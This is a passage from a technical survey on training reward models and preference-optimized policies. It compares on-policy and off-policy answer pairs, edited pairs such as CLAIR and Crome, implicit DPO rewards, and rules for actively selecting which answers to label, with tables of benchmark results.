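On-policy examples can also help when the reward model and policy come from different families. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to train Qwen3-8B-Base. Both answers in each training pair came from either the policy or Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. GPT-4.1 also judged the trained policies' win rates, and HealthBench, a test of medical answers, provided a second measure.

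| Source of the pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Pairs from the policy did better than pairs from Gemini on both measures. Using both sources improved the win rate but not the HealthBench score. *Chasing the Tail* interprets this as a sign that Gemini's answers taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 happens to prefer.

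It is less clear how shared origin might help. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from the language model they were built from. When reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts, those built from the same base model ranked its answers higher than other reward models did. The bias remained among reward models trained on the same pairs. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers, though the ranking test alone can't show that this happened during PPO.

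A reasoning judge may depend less on sharing an origin with the policy. Untrained GPT-OSS-120B, which was built by a different company than the Qwen models, was nearly as useful to the Qwen policy as untrained Qwen3-32B. But GPT-OSS-120B is also much larger, which may have offset some disadvantage from its different origin.

It is harder to tell why the reward models trained only on Skywork pairs gave weaker PPO results. Malik and colleagues attribute those results to a mismatch between the prompts in the pairs and the prompts used for PPO. But the pairs come from existing datasets, so they probably also lacked the Tulu policy's own answers. To separate the two explanations, one could sample new answers from Tulu to the Skywork prompts and train another reward model on those.

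### From one preference dataset to another

Changing datasets usually changes the prompts, the answers and the raters all at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well reward models cope with this. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trained on one at a time, and tested on the others in the same group. These are the accuracies of 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models trained on the datasets' original labels:

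| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, accuracy is highest when the training and test data come from the same dataset. Across both groups of datasets and two model families, reward models trained on a different dataset were 5.22 points less accurate on average.

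Le and colleagues mainly set out to study "weak-to-strong" training, in which a small reward model labels the pairs for a larger one. Using the small model's labels in place of the original ones lowered scores on unfamiliar datasets by a further 1.15 points on average. In these tests, then, the choice of dataset mattered more than the quality of the labels.

The larger model often became more accurate than its small teacher, but its lead on one dataset did not reliably predict its lead on another. One Qwen model beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. A second, trained with an extra term that rewards confident predictions, beat its teacher on the dataset it was trained on but did 0.39 points worse on a different one. By contrast, a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback led its teacher by 1.74 points on that dataset and by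 5.79 on HelpSteer3.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from unfamiliar answers. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 but only 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The raters may also have applied different standards. People chose the better answers in Anthropic Helpful, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings on several criteria. A reward model could perfectly predict the choices of the raters whose labels it was trained on, even on unfamiliar answers, and still disagree with another dataset's labels.

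In the mathematics experiment, the judges were always meant to assess correctness, so differences between them could not come from raters with different tastes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the possible causes in their own results. One could separate them by asking a single group of raters to label answers from two of the datasets, then testing whether a reward model trained on one set still loses accuracy on the other.

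## Edited pairs compared with a model's own answers

If the better answer in a preference pair is more accurate but also longer, friendlier and laid out as a list, it's unclear from the label which difference mattered to the judge. An editor can avoid much of this ambiguity by taking one answer and fixing only what is wrong with it.

### CLAIR: a stronger model revises the policy's answer

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, created edited pairs using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. In their method, CLAIR, the policy answers a prompt and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

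In one example, a user supplied a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asked how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" was.

| Part of the answer | Policy's answer | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| First count of Paris restaurants | 2 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Second count | 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5, with "60%" added |
| Verdict | Highly relevant | Highly relevant |
| Ending | Asks how the user would rate the example | Praises Paris as a culinary capital |

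The revision keeps the outline and corrects the count. It also drops a question and adds praise for Paris, so the two versions still differ in ways unrelated to the mistake.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. For the on-policy dataset, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers from the policy. The off-policy dataset took other models' answers from UltraFeedback, and about 80% of its preferred answers came from models weaker than the policy. For the last dataset, Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, which always counted as better than the policy's.

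They measured how alike the answers in each pair were using Jaccard similarity and edit distance. Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens in the two answers that appear in both, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other.

| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | 39.06% | 1,258 |
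| Off-policy judge | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.35% | 1,607 |

The two answers in an edited pair are the most alike, but only slightly more alike than two answers from the same policy. The revisions average more than a thousand character changes, so they aren't especially small.

### Results for each dataset and objective

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared five objectives for training the policy directly on the pairs, so their results apply to the policy's implicit reward and not to a separate reward model. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, $r_w$ and $r_l$, which both start at zero. If training takes them to −1 and −3, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the policy has become less likely to write the preferred answer.

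Their own objective, APO-zero, uses the loss

$$-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

which favours raising $r_w$ and lowering $r_l$ separately. Rewards of −1 and −3 give a loss of −0.22, while +1 and −1, which are equally far apart, give −0.46. A second version, APO-down, lowers both rewards but lowers the rejected answer's more. KTO-pair compares each reward with a baseline that rises as the policy moves away from its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning simply imitates the preferred answers.

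The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. The policy started at 41.45%. The first number is the change for the best of 18 checkpoints, and the number in brackets is the average change over all 18.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 (−1.68) | 4.00 (0.56) | 1.10 (−0.74) | −5.00 (−6.94) |
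| APO-zero | 7.65 (2.93) | 4.65 (0.02) | 0.80 (−1.99) | −1.70 (−2.72) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | 3.65 (1.60) | 2.70 (0.64) | −6.50 (−12.51) |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 (0.79) | 2.45 (−0.51) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.20 (−5.21) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 (−0.91) | 0.65 (−0.91) | −1.95 (−1.63) | 2.45 (0.49) |

(The last row probably contains misprints. The first two entries are identical, and the third has a best score below its average.)

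Training on CLAIR's edited pairs with APO-zero gave the largest gain, closing 45% of the gap between the policy and GPT-4-turbo. With DPO, however, training on the on-policy pairs raised the score by 4 points, while training on the edited pairs raised it by almost nothing. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that the right objective depends on whether the preferred answers are better than what the policy already writes. CLAIR's preferred answers usually are, so making them more likely helps. APO-down worked best on the off-policy dataset, where most of the preferred answers are no better than the policy's own.

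The lead of CLAIR's edited pairs is less certain than the 7.65-point gain suggests. Each result comes from a single training run, and picking the best checkpoint by its benchmark score inflates the gain. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, the best gains were 5.95 points for CLAIR, 5.35 for the on-policy pairs and 4.80 for the off-policy pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare answers, the on-policy pairs did better than CLAIR, gaining up to 7.63 points compared with up to 5.08.

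### The editor's style

In CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo edited all of the preferred answers and none of the rejected ones. If GPT-4-turbo has recognisable habits, a reward model can fit the labels equally well by rewarding correctness or by rewarding those habits, just as it could with correctness and length in the two-weight example. Smaller edits might not solve this, because one characteristic phrase in each revision is enough to identify the editor.

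Stronger Preferred gives some indirect evidence, since GPT-4-turbo also wrote all of its preferred answers. Those answers were good, because fine-tuning on them improved the policy, but every objective that contrasted them with the policy's answers lowered its best MixEval-Hard score. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that such objectives exploit any difference between the answers, and that CLAIR works because most of its differences are improvements. The result suggests that revising an answer is better than replacing it, but it does not show how much of CLAIR's remaining signal is style. One could test this by having GPT-4-turbo reword each rejected answer without improving it, so that both answers had its style.

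### Edited pairs for a separate reward model

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used edited pairs to train separate reward models. They added the pairs to UltraFeedback as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies the qualities that should decide whether an answer is good, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original.
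3. Some edited and some original pairs are attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The method, Crome, does not target length, formatting or any other particular misleading feature. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the same two answers then tie under an unrelated question, where neither is any use. The loss for a tie is

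$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart.

In the two-weight example, ties like these would force the weight on length to zero. A language model can instead fit them by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score, while still favouring length among relevant ones.

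Making some answers worse also helps Crome separate the editor's style from quality, just as shorter correct answers separated length from correctness in the two-weight example. The style then appears in the preferred answer of some pairs and the rejected answer of others. This assumes that the editor writes in the same style whether it improves an answer or damages it.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to reduce misleading cues. These are the accuracies of Bradley-Terry reward models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT on RewardBench:

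| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
| Harder chat | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

Crome's average was also higher than RRM's, by 2.6 points with a Qwen model and 5.5 points with a smaller Gemma model. Much of the improvement was in safety. RRM did better on ordinary chat with all three models and on harder chat with two of them.

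The researchers also tested the reward models on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text or code without changing which answer is better. When the reward models read both answers together, Crome was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy fell 19.78% from the original questions to the altered ones, while RRM's fell 21.54%. Most of Crome's lead on the altered questions therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

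In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice of answer for 45% of prompts and RRM's for 22%, with the rest tied. With 4 answers to choose from, the figures were 28% and 14%. In both cases, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that were not ties. Malik and colleagues found that good results in best-of-N sampling do not guarantee good results in reinforcement learning.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are imperfect and may change more than the intended quality. Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench when a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, made the edits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead uses edited pairs to correct specific biases in preference models, and cites earlier research in which untargeted edits sometimes failed because they were not diverse enough. Targeted edits avoid that problem but require someone to identify the bias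 first.

### When a model learns more from other models' answers

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs beat off-policy ones under most of the objectives that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that on-policy pairs are not better for every policy. They trained models with DPO for one or two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. In each round, the pairs came either from the policy itself or from the models whose answers are in UltraFeedback. A small model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, adjusted for length.

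| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Others | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| Policy | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Others, then others | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Others, then policy | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| Policy, then others | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| Policy, then policy | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

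Llama did best every time when trained on its own answers. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own answers and slightly better when trained on other models' answers. A second round on its own answers raised its score from 4.21% to 5.55%, still below its starting score. These differences are small, and Phi-2 wins only about one comparison in twenty, but Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern after one round. Its score rose from 5.41% to 7.24% when trained on other models' answers and fell to 4.85% when trained on its own.

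Zephyr benefited most from training first on answers from other sources and then on its own. Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely writes high-scoring answers, so it needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good answers and benefits more from high-quality examples.

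To separate diversity from quality, they gave Zephyr pairs of answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These off-policy answers were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's.

| Source of the pairs | Gain from the starting model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr | 5.58 | 12.51 |

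The first column supports the role of diversity, because Llama's better answers helped less than UltraFeedback's more varied ones. In the second column, Llama's answers helped more, but Zephyr's own answers helped most. Quality can't explain that result. Zephyr's win rate after the first round was 20.77%, below Llama's 24.59%, so its answers were probably no better than Llama's. Being on-policy seems to have helped separately from quality.

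### Predicting which source will help

Sun and colleagues offer a test for deciding which answers to use. For each prompt, they take two answers from the policy and two from other models, and have PairRM compare each of the policy's with each of the others'. If the policy's answers win more than half of these comparisons, it is in the second stage and should train on its own answers. (Their caption gives the formula for this score the other way round, but their algorithm and results fit this version.)

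Before DPO, the policy's answers won 62% of the time for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better source of answers in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its answers then won 58% of the time, but training on others' answers still helped it more.

Sun and colleagues also tried the test with SLiC-HF, another method for training on preference pairs. With this method, the test failed for Llama after a round of training on others' answers. Llama's own answers won 66% of the comparisons, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%.

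The test measures only which model's answers PairRM prefers, so its success doesn't show that diversity matters. A simpler reading is that a policy should learn from whichever model writes better answers. Zephyr's first round on Llama's answers is evidence against this, but it is only one comparison with one policy.

### The case for on-policy DPO

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer on-policy answers. As the policy gets closer to the best one, its answers cover the important cases better, so each new batch of comparisons is more informative than the last. In their simplified model, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as

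$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \sim \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, $R$ limits how far the best policy can be from the starting one, and $C$ is larger when the starting policy covers the best policy's answers poorly. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about 100,000 comparisons and on-policy training needs about 3,900, ignoring constant factors.

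The guarantee requires each batch to be large enough, and the minimum size grows with $C$. If the starting policy almost never writes a good answer, a small first batch may contain none, and the next policy may be no better. The proof also assumes a simple type of policy that can represent the best one.

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters wrote two summaries of each post, and a larger reward model chose the better one. The on-policy version trained on newly generated pairs in each of five rounds, while the off-policy version trained five times on the pairs from the first round. Over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, but the off-policy version levelled off early and then got worse.

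The on-policy version used five sets of labelled pairs and the off-policy version only one, so this comparison changes the amount of data as well as its source. Collecting all five sets from the starting policy would separate the two effects.

In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 31.97% to 45.44%, while off-policy DPO raised it to 41.26%. The off-policy version scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA (57.16% against 55.54%), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

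### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers mean different things by "off-policy". In the summary experiment and the main proof, the off-policy answers are old answers from the starting policy, while Sun and colleagues used answers from many other models. Kim and colleagues point out that when another model supplies the answers, $C$ should measure that model's coverage instead. A weak policy such as Phi-2 may cover good answers worse than a mixture of other models, and then the theory would give no reason to prefer the policy's own answers at the start.

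Which answers work better also depends on the strength of the policy. All three groups used Llama-3-8B-Instruct in at least one experiment, and on-policy DPO did better than off-policy DPO each time. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, answers from other sources worked better mainly for weaker models.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a mixture can work well when half the answers come from the current policy and half from a fixed set designed in advance to cover every relevant feature. In their simplified model, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$. Zephyr's best result also combined broad coverage with on-policy answers, but in successive stages. The fixed set would be hard to build for a real language model because it requires a known list of features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

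These findings may not carry over to separate reward models. In DPO, the policy learns from a preferred answer what to write as well as which answer is better. Phi-2 may have gained from other models' answers mainly because it needed to learn to write them. A separate judge only has to learn to evaluate answers. In the mathematics experiment, training the judge on a weak policy's own answers gave the best average result.

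### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compares DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models trained on the same pairs. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B separately on each of three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF). They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows results averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set.

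| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model were equally accurate on familiar data. On other datasets, both lost more than 10 points of accuracy, and the implicit reward lost about 3 points more than the explicit model. The largest difference the researchers report is 7 points. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data but in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data.

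There were exceptions when Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena. The implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset, and its average on RewardBench was higher, at 60.1% against 56.3%.

Since switching datasets changes several things at once, the researchers also tested two shifts separately with Gemma-2B. For a shift in answers, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new answers that two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote to held-out UltraFeedback prompts. For a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model in both tests.

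One possible reason is that the implicit reward has to model an answer's wording as well as its quality. The paper cites a conjecture that learning to generate preferred answers is harder than learning to tell them apart from rejected ones.

The difference matters when developers use a reward to label new on-policy answers. The researchers trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then ran two further rounds in which either the implicit reward or an explicit reward model labelled its latest answers. After the initial DPO training, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.09%. It rose to 13.86% with labels from the explicit model but only to 11.13% with labels from the implicit reward. Both versions drew on-policy answers to the same prompts, so the gap came from the labels and their effect on what the policy wrote in the second round.

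## Choosing which of a model's answers to label

A policy can generate far more answers than anyone can label, and a random sample of them may be mostly answers the reward model already scores correctly. *Active selection* uses a rule to decide which answers get labels. If the current policy generates all the answers, the examples stay on-policy, and the rule tries to select the most instructive ones, which is part of what a teacher does.

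### Convincing solutions with wrong answers

OpenAI researchers used such a rule to train a grader for mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared *outcome* reward models, which judge a whole solution, with *process* reward models, which judge each step. For the process model, people read solutions from a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as correct, incorrect or unclear. The researchers chose the solutions as follows:

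1. Sample many solutions to each problem.
2. Keep those whose final answer doesn't match the answer key.
3. Score them with the current process reward model, which multiplies together its probabilities that each step is correct.
4. Send the highest-scoring ones to people, and retrain the reward model on the new labels from time to time.

Suppose the reward model gives each of a solution's ten steps a 98% chance of being correct, which multiply to a score of about 0.82, but the final answer is wrong. At least one step must be wrong, so the reward model has made a confident mistake that a person can find. A random solution might contain only steps that the reward model already grades correctly.

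The resulting dataset has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Human labels cost too much for a full-scale comparison with random selection, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller one in which their large process reward model did the labelling. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions it chose, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. They estimate that this method was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

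The gain seemed to shrink slightly when the rule selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions, perhaps because selecting so many left little room for choice. Retraining the selector during data collection was unstable and did not improve results, for reasons the researchers could not diagnose.

The rule also biased the full dataset heavily towards wrong answers. An outcome reward model trained on it would have had too few correct solutions to learn from, so Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on 100 random solutions per problem instead. The bias probably does less harm to a process reward model, because a wrong solution still contains correct steps. If the first mistake is in step 7, the solution supplies six correct steps and one incorrect one. The rule creates a second bias because every selected solution looks convincing, including those in the 20% share of other solutions. The reward model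 therefore trains on few obviously bad solutions.

The rule requires an answer key, and people still have to find the mistakes. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that later methods need fewer human labels because they infer the quality of a step from final outcomes, but that finding the first error in a solution remains difficult. Its own method creates solutions with known errors and verifies them with a symbolic checker, so it curates examples instead of selecting from a model's answers.

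### Pairs on which the reward estimate is uncertain

Without an answer key, a developer can look for disagreement among several estimates of the reward. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, do this at Google DeepMind with 100 small networks that share the main body of one reward model:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which can form 120 pairs.
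2. For each pair, every network estimates the probability that a rater would choose one answer over the other.
3. The system sends the rater the pair whose estimates have the highest variance.
4. The reward model and the networks train on the rater's choice.

The variance is 0.16 if half the networks predict that an answer has a 90% chance of winning and the other half predict 10%, but it is zero if they all predict 50%. The rule therefore favours pairs whose labels would separate the candidate rewards, much like IMPEC's questions about robot behaviour.

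One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral".

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that uncertainty matters only when it leaves the order of two answers in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

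$$D - |\hat\Delta|$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference between the two scores and $D$ is the margin of error on either side. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3, give or take 2, and another has 0.2, give or take 1. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already settled, so the rule gives it −1. The second pair gets 0.8 and goes to the rater.

They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, the goal is to order each of $d$ unrelated pairs correctly, and one pair is a near-tie with a true difference of $\varepsilon$. A rule that selects pairs only by margin of error needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps selecting every pair until the near-tie is settled. Their rule needs roughly $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

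Zhao and Jun tested the rule on existing pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They froze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained only a linear layer on top of it, and acquired labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice and four other selection methods. The trained reward models also chose from 8 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged these choices. Both favoured, on average, the choices of the reward models trained with the rule at all three label counts, although some confidence intervals included zero.

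A linear layer suits this method because its margins of error are much easier to calculate than those of a fully trained network. Measuring success by held-out accuracy also favors the method, because misordering two almost equally good answers counts as a full error, even though it would do a policy little harm.

### The best answer against a random or the worst one

Many developers use a simpler rule. They sample $N$ answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst answer or a random one of the rest. With $N = 2$, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward a model learns from such pairs.

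Let $F(y)$ be the share of the pool that scores no higher than answer $y$. For $y$ to be the best of $N$, the other $N-1$ draws must all score lower, so good answers appear as the preferred one far more often than as the rejected one. When the pool is large and has no ties, the rewards that best fit the Bradley-Terry loss are approximately

$$r_{\text{random}}(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + c, \qquad r_{\text{worst}}(y) = (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + c$$

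where $c$ depends only on the prompt. Both put answers in the judge's order, but the size of a gap depends on where the answers stand in the pool and not on how much better one is.

| Answers compared, by percentile in the pool | Best against random, N = 2 | Best against random, N = 4 | Best against random, N = 16 | Best against worst, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th over 10th | 1.6 | 4.8 | 24.1 | 6.6 |
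| 90th over 50th | 0.6 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 99th over 90th | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

Training a reward model on pairs of the best answer and a random one produces a reward that rises steeply among poor answers and hardly at all among good ones. In reinforcement learning, such a reward would strongly discourage bad answers but do little to turn good answers into excellent ones. Pairing the best answer with the worst spreads out the rewards among both the worst and the best answers.

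The formulas assume that the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. In practice, it comes from the same $N$ answers as the preferred one, so the preferred one always wins the comparison. Training can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores, as with unanimous labels. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded, then as $N$ grows, the learned gaps approach those learned with a separate draw.

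A larger $N$ widens every gap, which makes the order easier to learn from few pairs, but it also reduces coverage. With $N = 2$, both answers come from the worse half of the pool 25% of the time. With $N = 16$, this happens about once in 65,000 prompts, because all 16 answers would have to come from that half. With $N = 16$, the reward model therefore gets almost no direct comparisons between two mediocre answers.

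In a synthetic test, a larger $N$ worked better when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N = 2$ did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than $N = 8$. A second test used answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. A larger $N$ again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs a smaller $N$ matched it and did not beat it. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$.

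The 2,048 pairs drawn from 16 answers each are a quarter as many as the 8,192 pairs, but they require twice as many generated answers and may not save any judging. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best of $N$ answers takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, which would be 4 for 16 answers. A knockout tournament of 16 has 4 rounds, but it takes 15 comparisons. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs need 30,720, while the 8,192 pairs need only 8,192 in total. A large $N$ saves effort if a person can spot the best answer at a glance, as with images, or if a cheap model narrows down the answers first.

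### Reshaping the pool

The formulas also suggest that adding mediocre answers to the pool can help a reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Suppose a harmful answer is at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one at the 30th. With $N = 4$ and random rejected answers, the learned gap between them is $3\log 3$, or about 3.3. If the developer doubles the number of answers that fall between them, the two move to about the 8th and 42nd percentiles, and the gap grows to 4.8.

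Pukdee and colleagues tested this by adding or removing answers from one score range at a time, then training reward models on pairs with $N = 4$. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers raised test accuracy most, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On school mathematics, removing mid-scoring answers helped and adding high-scoring ones hurt. On UltraFeedback, adding mid- or high-scoring answers hurt, and removing them helped.

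The safety result matches the theory's prediction, but the other two need more interpretation. For mathematics, Pukdee and colleagues explain that the pool was already strong, with most scores near those of the correct test answers, so the useful answers to add were lower-scoring ones. For UltraFeedback, they suggest that removing answers from a crowded range spreads the rest more evenly, though they call the supporting evidence weaker. A developer would need to know the pool's scores and which comparisons matter before using the principle. None of these tests involved training a policy on the resulting rewards.

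### Large gaps in a pool of thirty models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules on a more varied pool of answers, from 30 open models for each UltraFeedback prompt. Their best rules are designed to select two answers that differ widely in quality, without requiring all 30 to be judged. An ensemble of small networks estimates each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. DeltaUCB then picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the most. DRTS draws two sets of rewards at random from the ensemble's range of estimates, then picks the best answer under one set and the worst under the other.

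A large language model judged the selected pairs, and the ensemble learned from its judgments. To compare the finished datasets, the researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on each one twice, as a policy with DPO and as a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
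|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best against worst, after judging all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. DeltaUCB's policies scored higher on average than those from random choice, but about two-thirds of that lead came from AlpacaEval 2, and they were slightly behind on instruction-following.

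Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than choosing at random. For reward models it scored 1.9 points higher than random choice, which is within the noise. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap in quality gives a clearer signal than a close comparison. The last row shows that a large gap isn't enough to train a good reward model. One large model wrote every preferred answer and one small model wrote every rejected answer, so the reward model could fit the labels by learning to distinguish the two models' writing, much as it might learn an editor's style from edited pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of diversity.

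### Random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a policy's own answers, using on-policy DPO (called *online DPO* there). The active rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy gives its own answers a low probability on average. From those prompts, it then picks the answer pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

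They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from sets of 10,000 examples, giving both methods the same number of labels. The same judge labelled the pairs and measured how often the trained policy beat its starting version. These are some of the win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
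| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
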